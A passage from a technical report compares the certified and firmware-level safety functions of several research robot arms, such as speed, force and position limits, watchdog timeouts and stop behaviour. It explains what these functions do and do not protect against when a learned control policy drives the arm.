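| Position monitoring | Detects when points on the arm leave a permitted box or enter a forbidden one | PL d, Category 3 |
| Speed monitoring | Detects when any of these points moves too fast | PL d, Category 3 |
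| Standstill monitoring | Detects when any of these points moves during a standstill | PL d, Category 3 |
| Internal joint monitoring | Checks the position, speed or travel of single joints, with limits that users can't change | PL d, Category 3 |
| Tool power-off | Cuts the 48-volt supply to the gripper or tool | PL b, Category B |

The emergency stop input and the arm's stopping functions are also rated PL d, Category 3. The monitored points are the flange where the tool attaches, the elbow, the wrist and up to five spheres that the user places around the tool. If a long object in the gripper sticks out beyond the spheres, its far end may cross a boundary without triggering a stop.

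Only a user with the safety operator role can edit these limits, in a separate tool called Watchman, and that user must validate the changes before they take effect. Watchman also shows a checksum for the validated configuration. A mistake in the policy's code can raise the contact thresholds, but raising a speed limit in Watchman requires these steps.

The monitoring reacts only after the arm has crossed a limit. If the hand crosses the edge of its box at 1 m/s and takes 0.2 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, it ends up 10 cm outside. The safety operator has to move the boundary inwards to allow for this.

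Neither the table nor the rest of the manual lists a safety-rated function for force or torque. Franka Robotics states that the arm's other features are not safety-rated and that users may not rely on them. According to the operating manual, the arm's reaction to a collision depends on the user's programming and is not a safety feature. Universal Robots arms, by contrast, have a certified force limit. An integrator who needs dependable protection against excessive force from an FR3 has to provide it another way, such as by keeping people out of reach.

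The arm also has a mechanical safeguard. When it loses power, bolts lock all seven joints and hold the arm up without any working software. The arm sinks a few centimetres as the bolts engage, which is harmless in open space but could crush a finger under the tool. A power failure while the brakes are open can also make the control unit lose track of a joint's position. A safety operator then has to move that joint to a marked reference position and confirm it by eye before normal work can resume. The bolts don't limit speed or force while the arm is working.

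### Which functions work while outside code controls the arm

Position and speed monitoring would be the most useful safety functions for a learned policy, but for years labs couldn't combine them with external control. On system images before 5.10, FCI can't control the arm while either function is configured. The operating manual for image 5.10, from June 2026, warns of this only for older images, which implies that the combination now works. The hardware manual from the same month names 5.6.0 and 5.8 as the compatible images, and the restriction applies to both. A lab that reads only the hardware manual's table of functions could easily assume that its policy runs under a certified speed limit, when those images don't allow one under FCI control.

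Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3*, in an earlier edition for image 5.8, lists the internal monitoring of joint positions as a third function that excludes outside control. It is unclear whether the function is off while outside code runs, or whether outside control ends once the function has triggered. The company's example of using the internal monitoring of joint speed is recovery after a fault, which doesn't settle the question either. A lab should therefore not count on either function as a certified limit on its policy.

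The emergency stop and standstill monitoring still work when outside code controls the arm. If a light curtain or door switch on one of the arm's safe inputs triggers a standstill, the arm stops and the user's program receives an error. Once the area is clear, the arm stays still until the program sends a new command, whereas Franka's own tasks resume automatically.

Even this protection depends on the setup. According to the hardware manual, the default rules require a standstill whenever the two configurable safe inputs are open, so the arm won't move if nothing is connected to them. A lab can connect a safety device or, more cheaply, change the rule so that the arm moves regardless. The operating manual is inconsistent about the defaults, since one passage describes the scenario for automatic work as containing these standstill rules and another describes it as empty. The only way to find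 out which rules apply is to check Watchman on the arm itself.

FCI runs only in the arm's execution mode, where normal work doesn't require anyone to hold down an enabling switch. Franka Robotics' instructions for it require people to stay safely separated from the arm. The company's *FR3 certification remarks* also warns that research use, especially through FCI, may deviate from the product manual supplied with the certified arm.

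### What a torque-commanding policy can still do

Suppose a policy sends torque commands at 10 Hz, a fast loop ramps each change in torque at just under 1,000 newton-metres per second, and the lab has raised the contact thresholds for assembly work. The policy wrongly commands full torque at joint 1 while the arm is stretched out to the side. If the arm's inertia about that joint is 1 kg·m², the joint reaches its speed limit of 2.62 radians per second after 72 milliseconds, before the policy's next command. A hand 0.7 m from the axis is then moving at 1.8 m/s. The control unit aborts the motion for excessive speed only at that point, and the arm still has to brake. A policy that kept the joint slightly below the limit could continue moving the arm without triggering this abort.

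Image 5.10 should help here. With speed monitoring set to 0.25 m/s, the hand would reach the threshold after about 27 milliseconds, when the torque is less than a third of its maximum. The lab would lose performance, since the same limit applies to every movement, even when nobody is nearby.

The policy can also shake the arm. A torque that rises and falls steadily between −25 and +25 newton-metres ten times a second changes at exactly 1,000 newton-metres per second, so a slightly smaller or slower oscillation meets the necessary condition. Whether another check stops the oscillation depends on how the arm responds.

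Speed limits don't help when the arm presses on something without moving. With 87 newton-metres at joint 1, a hand 0.6 m from the axis pushes sideways with 145 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg load. The contact reflex would stop this push at the example threshold of 20 newtons, but not if the lab has raised the thresholds above the force and torques involved. If the robot's hand is holding someone's arm against a fixture, it is stationary and inside its permitted box, so position and speed monitoring would not detect the push.

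Someone can still press the emergency stop, which removes the motor torque but also locks the joints, so the hand may stay where it is. To free the person, a helper has to release a joint with the unlocking tool or, if the person's life is in danger, force the arm away by hand, which damages the arm.

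## Universal Robots arms: limits held by a certified safety controller

Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, builds six-joint arms that can work beside people in factories. Unlike the FR3, they have a safety-rated limit on force. A standard controller moves the arm, while a safety controller compares the motion with stored limits and can remove power from the motors. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) explains that the safety system detects violations of these limits, and the robot controller tries to prevent them by slowing or stopping the arm in time.

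The safety electronics have their own circuit board. Universal Robots' *Service Handbook* (2026) describes separate status lights on it for "Safety A" and "Safety B", which fits the two-channel structure usual in Category 3.

The arm can therefore stop in two ways, according to Universal Robots' *Stop recovery*. When the arm comes close to a limit, the standard controller can trigger a "protective stop". The motors stay powered, and the program can resume from where it stopped. If the arm exceeds a safety limit, or the safety system finds a fault, the arm makes a category 0 stop. Someone then has to restart the safety system, power up the arm and run the program again from the beginning. The ISO robot standards use "protective stop" differently, for a stop triggered by a device such as a light curtain, which Universal Robots calls a "safeguard stop".

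### What the safety functions limit

After a violation, the arm enters a recovery mode in which it can't run programs. A person moves it back within its limits by hand or from the touchscreen, under recovery limits that users can't change. Comparing the tolerances in the table with these recovery limits gives a sense of how large the tolerances are.

| Function | What it limits | Tolerance | Limit in recovery mode |
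|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of each joint | 5° | Off |
| Joint speed | Speed of each joint | 1.15°/s | 30°/s |
| Safety planes | Position of tool and elbow | 40 mm | Off |
| Tool orientation | Direction the tool points | 3° | Off |
| Speed | Speed of tool and elbow | 50 mm/s | 250 mm/s |
| Force | Force at tool and elbow | 25 N | 100 N |
| Momentum | Momentum of the whole robot | 3 kg m/s | 10 kg m/s |
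| Power | Mechanical power of the joints | 10 W | 80 W |
| Stopping time | Time needed to stop | 50 ms | Not listed |
| Stopping distance | Distance travelled while stopping | 40 mm | Not listed |

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* rates all of these PL d, Category 3. It also describes a factory-set torque limit on each joint that users can't change. Exceeding it causes a category 0 stop. A lab can't raise this limit through a configuration mistake, but it also can't adapt the limit to a delicate task.

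Monitoring the speed of the tool and elbow covers the straight section between them, because no point on a rigid section moves faster than its faster end. A tool that extends beyond the monitored point isn't covered. The UR3e's last joint can turn at 360° a second, so the tip of a tool that reaches 20 cm sideways from that joint's axis can move at 1.26 m/s while the centre of the mounting flange stays still. The integrator has to enter the tool's position in the safety settings or restrict the joint's speed.

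The force limit is meant for clamping, when the arm presses someone against a surface. In a collision, momentum matters more. If an arm with a momentum of 10 kg m/s hits something and stops in 50 milliseconds, the average force is 200 newtons, twice the recovery-mode force limit. DGUV gives a related reason for combining force monitoring with speed monitoring, which is that the arm keeps moving during the time the system needs to react.

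The power function adds up each joint's torque multiplied by its speed:

P = Σ τᵢωᵢ

When the sum reaches the power limit, the function reduces torque but maintains speed. At 80 watts, an arm moving at 1 m/s can push with at most 80 newtons, assuming all the power goes into the push. At 0.25 m/s, the same power allows 320 newtons. At a standstill, the power is zero however hard the arm presses, so a force limit is needed as well.

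The stopping functions continuously limit the arm's speed so that it can always stop within the set time or distance. If an arm moving at 1 m/s brakes evenly to a stop in 300 milliseconds, it travels 15 cm. To stop within 10 cm at the same braking rate, its speed can be at most 0.82 m/s. The joint-position limits, safety planes and orientation limits also allow for stopping distance, so the arm slows before it reaches a boundary. On the FR3, the integrator has to move the boundary inwards to get this margin.

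### Choosing a setting with the tolerance in mind

The user manual labels the tolerances "accuracy", and a careful integrator allows for an error in either direction. Suppose the risk assessment permits 140 newtons at the tool. With a tolerance of 25 newtons, a setting of 140 might allow 165, so the integrator should enter 115 at most. The arm might also stop 25 newtons below that setting, so the task shouldn't require more than 90. Together, the two margins reduce the usable force to less than two-thirds of what the assessment permits.

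Tolerances matter most when the limits are set low. A 50 mm/s error is 5% of a 1 m/s speed limit but 20% of a 250 mm/s limit, and the arm has 44% more kinetic energy at 300 mm/s than at 250 mm/s. The 3 kg m/s momentum tolerance is nearly a third of the recovery-mode limit. If the gripper is half a metre from the shoulder joint, a 5° error at that joint moves the gripper about 44 mm, which could be the whole gap between it and a fixture.

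### Turning a force limit into joint torques

The motors produce torque, and the force at the tool depends on the arm's pose. A sideways push of F newtons at a distance r from a joint's axis requires a torque of

τ = Fr

The safety function continuously calculates how much torque each joint may produce in the current pose without exceeding the force limit at the tool or elbow, and the joints keep their output within that range. With a limit of 100 newtons, the base joint may use 40 newton-metres to push when the tool is 0.4 m from the base axis, but only 10 newton-metres when it is 0.1 m away.

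In two situations, the manual warns, the arm can still exert high forces at low speed. One is when the arm is nearly straight and pushes outwards, like a knee straightening under a load. For two links of equal length L, with the elbow bent by an angle θ from straight, the outward force is

F = τ / (L sin(θ/2))

If each link is 0.25 m long and the elbow produces 10 newton-metres, the force is 57 newtons with the elbow bent at a right angle. With the elbow only 10° from straight, the same torque produces about 460 newtons. Keeping the force below 100 newtons in that pose would require limiting the elbow to about 2 newton-metres, and friction in the gears could plausibly hide an error of that size. An integrator can avoid the problem by using the joint-position limit to keep the elbow from straightening fully, with a 5° margin for the tolerance.

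The other situation occurs when the tool is close to the base and moves around it. The lever arm is then short, so a torque of 10 newton-metres produces a force of 200 newtons at 5 cm from the axis.

A separate safety function limits the torque of the three wrist joints so that they don't trap anything between the wrist, the load and the lower arm. It is on by default, but users have been able to turn it off since version 5.25 of the arm's software. The function also reduces the torque available at the larger joints, so the arm may push much less hard than the force limit permits. If a lab turns it off to help a policy press harder, the wrist may exceed the certified force limit, and the lab has to prevent trapping in some other way.

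### Why the back-off doesn't count

When the force limit stops the arm, the standard controller moves it back to where it was before the force became too high. This "back-off" can free a trapped hand, but Universal Robots excludes it from the safety function because the standard controller performs it. The safety controller allows a fixed time before it initiates a stop, and that time is part of the function's response time.

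If the standard controller crashes while the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, the certified function can still stop the arm, but the arm's retreat isn't guaranteed. The hand may stay trapped even if the stop works correctly. Whoever assesses the risk must therefore assume that the arm stays where it stops, and provide a way to free the person.

### A failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

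Universal Robots states that each safety function has a rate of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which averages to less than one in about 634 years of continuous running. At that limit, 1,000 arms running day and night would have about 1.6 dangerous failures of a given function each year.

Universal Robots (2018) gave the joint speed limit a dangerous failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 950 years of operation. The company says it has since updated its figures to allow more design flexibility in case of supply problems. The 2018 rate and the updated rate are both within PL d.

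The figure covers only the robot's part of a protective function. If a light curtain with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour triggers the stop, the combined rate is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 408 years, before counting any other device in the chain. The figure also leaves out limits set too high, tool positions entered wrongly, and any injury the arm can cause while staying within its limits.

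It is also not an accident rate, because a failed speed limit does no harm until something drives the arm too fast. A tested factory program that repeats one movement may never do that, but a policy learning by trial and error could do it many times a day. A limit with the same reliability therefore leaves more risk when the arm depends on it more often.

### When a policy sends the commands

An outside computer can stream joint positions, joint speeds, tool speeds, tool poses or joint torques to the arm. *Reverse interface* documents these options for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of open-source robot software. Universal Robots advertises the torque option as a way to deploy AI and reinforcement learning faster. *Universal Robots Introduces Direct Torque Control Interface* describes an example in which developers trained gear-assembly policies in thousands of simulated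 environments and ran them on a UR10e through a custom controller.

The standard controller checks whether the path requested by position commands makes sense. Universal Robots' *C204 Path sanity check failed* lists errors for a sudden change in the target position and for a target that doesn't match the commanded speed. A policy that jumps from one target to another can trigger these errors even if the arm touches nothing. Another error may appear if the arm can't follow its path, which Universal Robots' *C153 Position deviates from path* attributes to a collision or a wrong setting, such as an incorrect payload.

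Torque commands bypass many of the standard controller's features for handling contact. According to Universal Robots' *direct_torque*, the user's program has to send a torque for every joint 500 times a second, and the user is responsible for keeping the arm within its safety limits. The controller still compensates for gravity, and the arm still stops if the torques take it past a safety limit.

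If the program misses a time step, the arm returns to position control and needs another command to tell it how to continue or stop. To avoid network delays, Universal Robots recommends running the fast loop on the robot's own controller and sending it only targets or gains from outside. As on the FR3, that loop can keep running after the policy freezes, so this fallback doesn't protect against every frozen policy.

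In the earlier example, a stale torque accelerated a joint at 10 radians per second squared. That joint would reach a speed limit of 30° a second after about 52 milliseconds, or a limit set at the UR3e's maximum base speed of 180° a second after 314 milliseconds. A timeout in the fast loop could act before the joint reached either limit.

### Repeated stops near a threshold

A policy that works close to a limit will keep stopping the arm. Suppose the force limit is 100 newtons and the policy presses a part into place with 90, give or take 10. A 10-newton overshoot reaches the limit, and because of the limit's tolerance, the arm might stop at 75. The arm can therefore stop even when the policy is doing the task correctly.

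The *Service Handbook* treats such stops as a sign of a badly designed application. If they happen daily, Universal Robots tells users to change the application, for example by reducing acceleration. A program may never clear a stop automatically, which makes it hard for a lab to train a policy overnight. Ignoring stops also voids the warranty.

The interface doesn't fully enforce the rule. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* lists commands that let an outside computer unlock a protective stop, restart the safety system and power up the arm. After 50 protective stops of one type on one joint within eight hours (about one every ten minutes), the software raises a special error and requires a wait of at least five seconds, which a script can easily do. ROS's *Robot state helper* describes a program that can start the arm and release its brakes automatically.

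Frequent stops also give users a reason to loosen the limits. Advice in the forum thread *Increasing Position Deviation Threshold for C153 Protective Stop on UR5e*, which concerns a robot following paths from an outside computer, was that users can't raise the stop threshold directly and can only set the safety limits to their least restricted values. That could reduce needless stops, but it would also let the arm move faster or press harder everywhere else.

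### Who can change the limits

Changing a limit requires the safety password. The arm has no power during the change, and a person has to inspect the new configuration on the screen and confirm it before the arm can run again. A checksum in the corner of the screen changes whenever someone applies new safety settings, so an operator can compare it with the expected value before starting work.

The remote interface has no command for changing a limit. It can load an installation file, which includes a safety configuration, but the load fails if that configuration still needs confirmation. A bug in the policy's program therefore can't raise the force limit through this interface.

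The password protects the settings only if the lab keeps it secret. Universal Robots' *Unlock Safety Settings* gives the default password for PolyScope X, the newer version of the company's operating software. On PolyScope 5, the owner must create a safety password, but the manual gives the default administrator password, which also opens the robot's Linux root account. A lab should change any default password before it connects the arm to a network.

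Ordinary programs can still change some settings that affect force. A program can switch between stored payload descriptions while it runs, for instance after the arm picks something up. As on the FR3, a wrong weight can distort the force estimate. A 2 kg error could shift the estimate by about 20 newtons, nearly the whole tolerance of the force limit.

### Sharp tools and faces

A force limit doesn't account for the area of contact. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through an edge of a tenth of a square centimetre. The safety controller permits both. It also doesn't distinguish a push against someone's forearm from the same push against an eye.

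The user manual also warns that the safety system doesn't protect or monitor the tool. A safeguard stop doesn't affect the tool's power supply or signals, so a motorised blade could keep spinning after the arm has stopped. An emergency stop cuts the tool's power at the arm, but a gripper that needs power to hold its load may then drop it. The safety planes restrict only the elbow, the flange and the tool positions that the integrator has defined, so other parts of the arm can cross them.

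The arm can respond to its surroundings in a limited way by switching between two sets of limits, called Normal and Reduced. An integrator can connect a laser scanner to a safety input so that the arm uses the lower limits when someone approaches. The change can take up to 500 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 75 cm in that time, so the scanner must detect them at least 75 cm before they reach the area where the lower limits must apply, plus the distance they walk during the scanner's own delay.

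## Low-cost learning arms: limits and timeouts in motor firmware

Many of the arms that robot-learning labs use have no safety controller. The YAM, a six-joint arm that costs $2,999 according to I2RT's *YAM Standard*, takes its commands from the user's computer over a CAN bus, a cable that all six motor drives share. The SO-101, a cheaper arm with five joints and a gripper, works much the same way over a USB connection. On such arms, the firmware in each motor drive is the lowest programmable layer. It keeps running when the computer crashes, but each drive measures only its own joint.

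### Current, speed, position and temperature

A drive limits torque by limiting current. The torque at a joint is roughly

τ ≈ N K_t I

where I is the motor current, K_t the motor's torque constant and N the gear ratio. MAB Robotics' *Safety*, a page on the company's MD motor drives, works through an example. To hold a motor with a constant of 0.091 newton-metres per ampere and a 9:1 gear to 2 newton-metres, the user sets the current limit to 2 / (9 × 0.091), or 2.44 amperes. The drive applies this limit after all the user's other limits, so a bad target or a wrong stiffness can't get past it. A change of hardware can. If someone puts the same motor behind a 40:1 gear and keeps the setting, the joint can produce about 8.9 newton-metres.

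A shoulder joint also has to carry the arm. Suppose the arm loads the shoulder like a 1 kg mass 0.6 m away. Holding it out horizontally takes 5.9 newton-metres, so a limit of 10 newton-metres leaves some margin for movement. Gravity helps the motor push down and opposes it when pushing up, so the hand can press down with about 26 newtons but push up with only 7. The shoulder's drive can't correct for this, because the load depends on the angles of the other joints.

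Speed and position limits often apply only in some control modes. On MAB's drives, the torque limit applies in every mode, but the speed and position limits don't apply when the program commands torque directly. Those two limits clip the target, so an outside push can still carry the joint past them. The moteus drives from mjbots also limit measured speed by reducing output power above one speed and cutting it to zero at a higher one, according to mjbots' *Configuration Parameters*. On the YAM, the joint limits are in a model file on the user's computer, according to I2RT's *YAM Arm*, so a program that controls the motors without that file bypasses them.

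Temperature cut-outs prevent overheating that a current limit can allow. One joint module in I2RT's *Motors* has a rated torque of 8.9 newton-metres and a peak of 28. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so the peak torque produces about ten times as much heat as the rated torque. A current limit set for the peak would allow that heating indefinitely. I2RT's modules shut down when they get too hot, while moteus drives first reduce the torque and then, at a higher temperature, remove it. An arm that loses torque this way may drop whatever it is holding up.

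### Servo settings on the SO-101 and on Dynamixels

LeRobot, Hugging Face's software library for robot learning, writes several settings to the SO-101's servos when it configures the arm. LeRobot's *SO-101* lists a position gain of 16, reduced from the default 32 to prevent shaking. This halves the servo's immediate response to a given position error. For the gripper only, the code sets the maximum torque to 50%, the protection current to 250 and the overload torque to 25. The other joints have only the factory torque limit, which is 100% unless the owner changes it.

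AIFITLAB's *FEETECH STS Servo*, a table of settings for this servo family, gives the current in steps of 6.5 milliamperes, so 250 is about 1.6 amperes. By default, a load above 80% for two seconds triggers the overload protection, which reduces the torque to 20%. LeRobot's page describes its overload torque setting of 25 as the percentage of torque that remains after an overload, but AIFITLAB's describes the setting as the load that starts the timer. Feetech's *Product Specification STS3215* (2020) also gives 80% as a trigger, which supports AIFITLAB's reading. If that reading is right, a gripper that squeezes with more than 25% torque for two seconds drops to 20%, so at the 50% LeRobot allows, it would lose more than half its torque.

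Two seconds may also be too long to protect the gears. Pratkanis (2026), in *Feetech STS3215 Gears Stripped*, reported losing three servos on an SO-101. The gears stripped in stalls above 15% of maximum torque, or about 0.44 newton-metres, and the arm couldn't move at all with the limit set that low. This is one owner's experience, but on that arm no torque limit could have protected the gears and still let the arm move.

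Dynamixel servos, made by ROBOTIS, have more limits, but not all of them work at the same time. The 18-gram servo described in ROBOTIS's *XL330-M288-T* applies its position limits only in ordinary position mode and its current limit only in the two modes that control current, so a lab that wants both has to enforce one in its own code. A limit on motor voltage works in every mode and reduces torque and speed together. Position mode sets no speed limit by default, and at 5 volts the unloaded servo can turn at 103 revolutions per minute, or nearly 11 radians per second. ROBOTIS says the XL430 and XC430 models don't support current control.

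A program can't change a Dynamixel's stored limits while the motor's torque is on, so a stray write during a movement has no effect. On moteus drives, by contrast, changes take effect immediately.

### How long a watchdog waits

A command watchdog in the drive, which restarts with every message, handles the case in which the computer goes silent.

| Drive or servo | Timeout | What happens then | How to turn it off |
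|---|---|---|---|
| YAM motors | 400 ms from the factory | Motor reports an error and damps the joint | Run a configuration tool, then cycle the power |
| MAB MD | 250 ms by default, settable from 1 to 2,000 ms | Drive stage shuts down | Set it to 0 |
| moteus | Set in seconds | Power off, hold, damp or brake, as the user chooses | Set it to "nan" (not a number) |
| Dynamixel XL330 | Off by default, settable from 20 ms to 2.54 s | Servo stops and rejects new targets | Set it to 0 |
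| Feetech STS (SO-101) | None listed | | |

The YAM's 400-millisecond timeout, which I2RT's *Hardware Setup* describes as a guard against runaway motion if the CAN connection drops, is long for a moving arm. In that time, a joint turning at 2 radians per second covers 0.8 radian, and the end of a 0.6 m arm travels about half a metre. With MAB's 250-millisecond timeout, it travels 30 cm. The WAM arm's separate safety system shuts the arm down after 16 milliseconds without communication, according to Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions*. At the same speed and reach, the hand would move about 2 cm in that time.

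These distances assume that the last command set a speed. If it instead set a torque that accelerates the joint at 10 radians per second squared, as in the earlier example, a joint starting from rest also turns 0.8 radian in 400 milliseconds, but by then it is moving at 4 radians per second.

The joint also has to slow down after the timeout. A damped joint produces a torque against its motion of k_d times its speed, so a joint moving horizontally at speed ω coasts through an angle of

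Δq = Iω / k_d

where I is now the arm's inertia. For the 1 kg arm, the inertia is 0.36 kg·m². With a damping of 6 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the joint coasts another 0.12 radian, which adds 7 cm at the hand.

A shorter timeout would stop the arm sooner but also more often. Learning code usually runs on an ordinary operating system, where a 100-millisecond pause is not unusual. With a 400-millisecond timeout, a policy running at 10 Hz can miss two commands in a row without stopping the arm. A 16-millisecond timeout would require a separate loop that sends at least 63 messages a second.

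Recovery from a timeout also differs. mjbots' *moteus reports mode 11* explains that a moteus drive that has timed out ignores commands until it receives a stop command, which keeps the arm from starting again unexpectedly when the program resumes. On the XL330, the program clears the error by setting the watchdog to zero. This also turns the watchdog off, so the program has to set it again before moving the servo. By default, the servo also loses the setting at power-down, so a lab that configured the watchdog once may run without it the next day.

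### Silence and wrong commands

A steady stream of wrong commands never trips a watchdog. If a policy sends a bad target 30 times a second, a 400-millisecond timer resets every 33 milliseconds and never expires. The arm could swing back and forth at 2 radians per second for hours without triggering it.

On the XL330, the watchdog counts any instruction packet as communication, even a request to read the servo's temperature. If the policy freezes while another part of the program keeps logging joint angles, the watchdog doesn't trip and the servo keeps its last target. mjbots recommends resending commands while a program waits, because the watchdog would otherwise stop the motor during every pause. A lab that resends them from a separate thread needs an extra timeout on the policy, as it does with the FR3.

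In arms sold by Trossen Robotics, a controller between the computer and the motors catches some wrong commands by checking both the commands and their effects. According to the company's *Error Codes*, it compares each joint's reported position, speed and effort with its limits, and sets every joint to idle if any value is out of range. It also rejects commands that are infinite or not a number. A swing towards someone's head at a permitted speed would pass all of these checks, but lowering the speed limit from 2 to 0.5 radians per second would slow the end of a 0.6 m arm from 1.2 to 0.3 m/s.

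### How users remove the limits

When a YAM arm keeps going into damping, I2RT's *Troubleshooting* attributes it to a control loop that is too slow. It suggests speeding up the loop, disabling the timeout for testing, or asking the sales team for bulk firmware with the timeout already disabled. Only the first addresses the cause. A 10 Hz policy should send four commands in 400 milliseconds, so a timeout means the program has stalled for several steps. Disabling the timeout doesn't fix the stall, and it lets the arm keep following an old command until the program resumes.

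Users can also easily disable the timeout by accident. Running I2RT's "set_timeout" tool without an extra option turns the timeout off, and unless the user specifies a motor, it does so on motors 1 to 7, which covers the whole arm. The change takes effect after the next power cycle, by which time the user may have forgotten it.

I2RT warns that without the timeout, a failed gravity-compensation loop can produce "uncontrolled positive-feedback torque". By default, the YAM starts in a mode in which the computer continuously calculates the torque needed to support the arm's weight, so a person can move the arm as if it were weightless. I2RT explains that if this loop fails, the motors keep applying the last torque. The 1 kg arm in the earlier example needs 5.9 newton-metres to stay horizontal. If the loop fails there and someone lifts the arm to 60° above horizontal, supporting it takes only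 half that torque, and the other 2.9 newton-metres accelerate it upwards at about 8 radians per second squared. The excess grows as the arm rises. I2RT therefore tells users who disable the timeout to give the motors a position target, which makes each drive pull its joint towards a fixed angle.

Limits are just as easy to remove on other drives. On MAB's drives, setting both ends of the position range to zero disables the position limits, and an unfinished configuration file could easily contain zeros. A program controlling a moteus drive can override its timeout with a single command. The moteus also has a fixed-voltage mode in which neither the current limit nor the commanded torque limit works, although the drive still shuts down when it overheats.

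Universal Robots requires a password and a person's confirmation to change a safety limit. On a moteus or Dynamixel bus, settings travel over the same cable as movement commands, and the policy's own program can often write both. In LeRobot, for example, the servo enforces the gripper limits, but the learning code sets their values. The limits stay in force if that code crashes, but a bug in it could change them.

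### Stretch stops during fast moves

Hello Robot's Stretch, a mobile robot with a lift and an arm that extends horizontally, uses motor current to detect contact. Software on its computer converts a contact threshold into a current limit, and the motor controller stops the joint when the current exceeds that limit, according to Hello Robot's *Contact Models*. The company calls this a guarded contact. This method needs no force sensor, but the motor also draws current to accelerate the arm, overcome friction and carry a load.

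In a support thread, *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, a user reported that the arm stopped by itself at about 0.25 m/s or faster, although it had touched nothing. It worked normally at the default 0.14 m/s. Hello Robot replied that fast motion or a heavy payload can exceed the factory threshold, and recommended a less sensitive one. Its example raised the threshold for one direction from about 56 newtons to 80, and the user confirmed that changing the value solved the problem. Hello Robot cautioned that these figures aren't accurate in newtons. If they are at least proportional to force, the arm could press over 40% harder before stopping, even during slow moves that had never caused a false stop.

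Hello Robot's *Practical guide to guarded contacts* describes a more careful method. A calibration program moves the joint through its range four times and measures the effort it needs. In the guide's example, the arm generally needed less than 25% of the maximum motor current, and the program raised the contact threshold for extending from about 36% to 42%. Friction tends to increase as the robot ages, so the threshold may have to rise again. Friction also varies along the arm's travel, so the same threshold could allow nearly twice the contact force at one point as at another. With a 42% threshold, 17 percentage points remain for pushing on an obstacle where friction takes 25% of the current, and 32 remain where it takes 10%.

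A guarded contact ends as soon as the joint receives a new motion command. This suits a program that sends one movement and waits for the result. A policy that sends a new target every 100 milliseconds would keep restarting the arm, which would push against the obstacle each time. The robot's software reports and counts contacts, so a wrapper can stop sending targets after the first contact. Users can also switch guarded contacts off.

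### Holding, damping or dropping

When a drive detects a fault, it has to put the joint in some safe state, and on an arm without brakes every option has a drawback. mjbots' *New "hold position" watchdog timeout mode for moteus* (2023) describes the four options on a moteus drive.

Removing power lets the motor spin freely, and a raised arm drops. Without friction, the hand of the 1 kg arm would reach 2.4 m/s after falling 30 cm from horizontal. Gear friction would slow it by an amount that depends on the arm.

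Damping lets the arm sink more slowly. The arm stops accelerating when the damping torque equals the torque from gravity, at a speed of

ω = τ_gravity / k_d

With the same damping of 6 newton-metre-seconds per radian, the arm falls at about 1 radian per second, or 0.6 m/s at the hand. In free fall, it would have about 17 times as much kinetic energy after dropping 30 cm. Damping also lets a person push the arm away, as long as they push slowly. But the arm still comes down, and its full weight may end up on a hand under the gripper. Moteus drives allow a cap on the damping torque, but if it is set too low, the arm can keep speeding up. For example, a cap of 5 newton-metres can't balance the 5.9 newton-metres from gravity when the arm is near horizontal.

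VideoSDK, whose software lets people operate robots remotely, holds the arm in position by default after a fault because cutting the torque would drop a loaded arm. Holding position requires a working drive, angle sensor and power supply, and if the arm has trapped someone, holding may keep them trapped. While a moteus drive holds position, only its current limit caps the torque.

The fourth choice, called "brake", connects the motor's three phases together so the motor resists rotation. The arm sinks as it does with damping, and the user can't adjust how fast. Braking doesn't need running firmware, so it still works after some failures that would disable damping or holding.

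Software running above the drives can add its own stop. Toyota Research Institute's program for YAM arms supports a foot switch, which the institute's *Safety* calls a "soft" emergency stop. Pressing it makes the arms hold their positions for five seconds and then move to their home position. The institute warns against relying on the switch as the main safeguard because the motors have no brakes and the switch doesn't cut their power. The return home could also drag someone who is caught in the arm.

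A mechanical brake can keep an arm from sinking when its motors are unpowered. The actuator described in ROBOTIS's *YM070-210-A051-RH* has a spring-applied brake, but the actuator weighs 980 grams, more than 50 times as much as the XL330. Its watchdog is also off by default.

For the SO-101, the documented response to lost communication is manual. Seeed Studio's *Getting Started with SO-ARM100 and SO-ARM101 Robotic Arms in LeRobot* tells users to stay at least a metre away and, if communication fails, to stop the program and switch off the power. LeRobot also turns off the motors' torque by default when it disconnects normally. A raised arm can fall in either case, so users should check what is underneath it before switching off the power.

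## Barrett WAM: a separate safety board and joints that yield when pushed

The WAM (Whole Arm Manipulator) is a research arm from the American company Barrett Technology, with four joints, or seven with the optional wrist. Unlike the low-cost arms, it has a separate computer that can stop the motors. Steel cables connect the motors to the main joints with so little friction that a person can push the arm aside, and this protection needs no computer.

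According to Barrett's *Mechanical and Electrical Architecture*, a control PC reads each motor's angle from its drive every 2 milliseconds, calculates new torques and sends them back over a CAN bus. A safety board in the arm's base monitors the same bus and stops the arm when the messages show a fault.

### What triggers a stop

| What the board checks | Default threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
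| Joint speed, before homing | 2 rad/s at any joint | Idle |
| Arm speed, after homing | 1 m/s at the elbow or at a point 35 cm beyond it | Idle |
| Commanded torque | 5,204 units at any motor | Idle |
| Communication | 16 ms of silence from the PC or any drive | Emergency stop |
| Supply voltage | Above 57 V | Emergency stop |

Homing means placing the arm in a known pose so that the software can work out its joint angles. Until the arm is homed, the board can't calculate the elbow's speed, so it checks each joint separately. This check is looser because a joint turning at 2 radians per second moves a point 0.9 m away at 1.8 m/s, and several joints moving together can add to that.

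By the conversion in Barrett's 2008 *WAM Arm User's Manual*, 5,204 units is about 5.1 amperes, or 1.9 newton-metres at one of the four main motors. The board checks the torque the PC commands, so it can react before the arm picks up speed. It also checks commands while the arm is idle and blocks activation if the PC is already sending a torque, so that the arm doesn't jump when someone presses the button.

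The 16-millisecond timeout equals eight control cycles and is far shorter than the YAM's. It is practical only because the PC runs a real-time operating system, which avoids the long pauses of an ordinary one. Even then, according to Barrett, a control thread loses its timing guarantee if it prints a line of text, so a debugging message could cause an emergency stop. As on the FR3, a frozen policy won't trip the timeout if the control thread keeps running.

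### Braking with the motor windings

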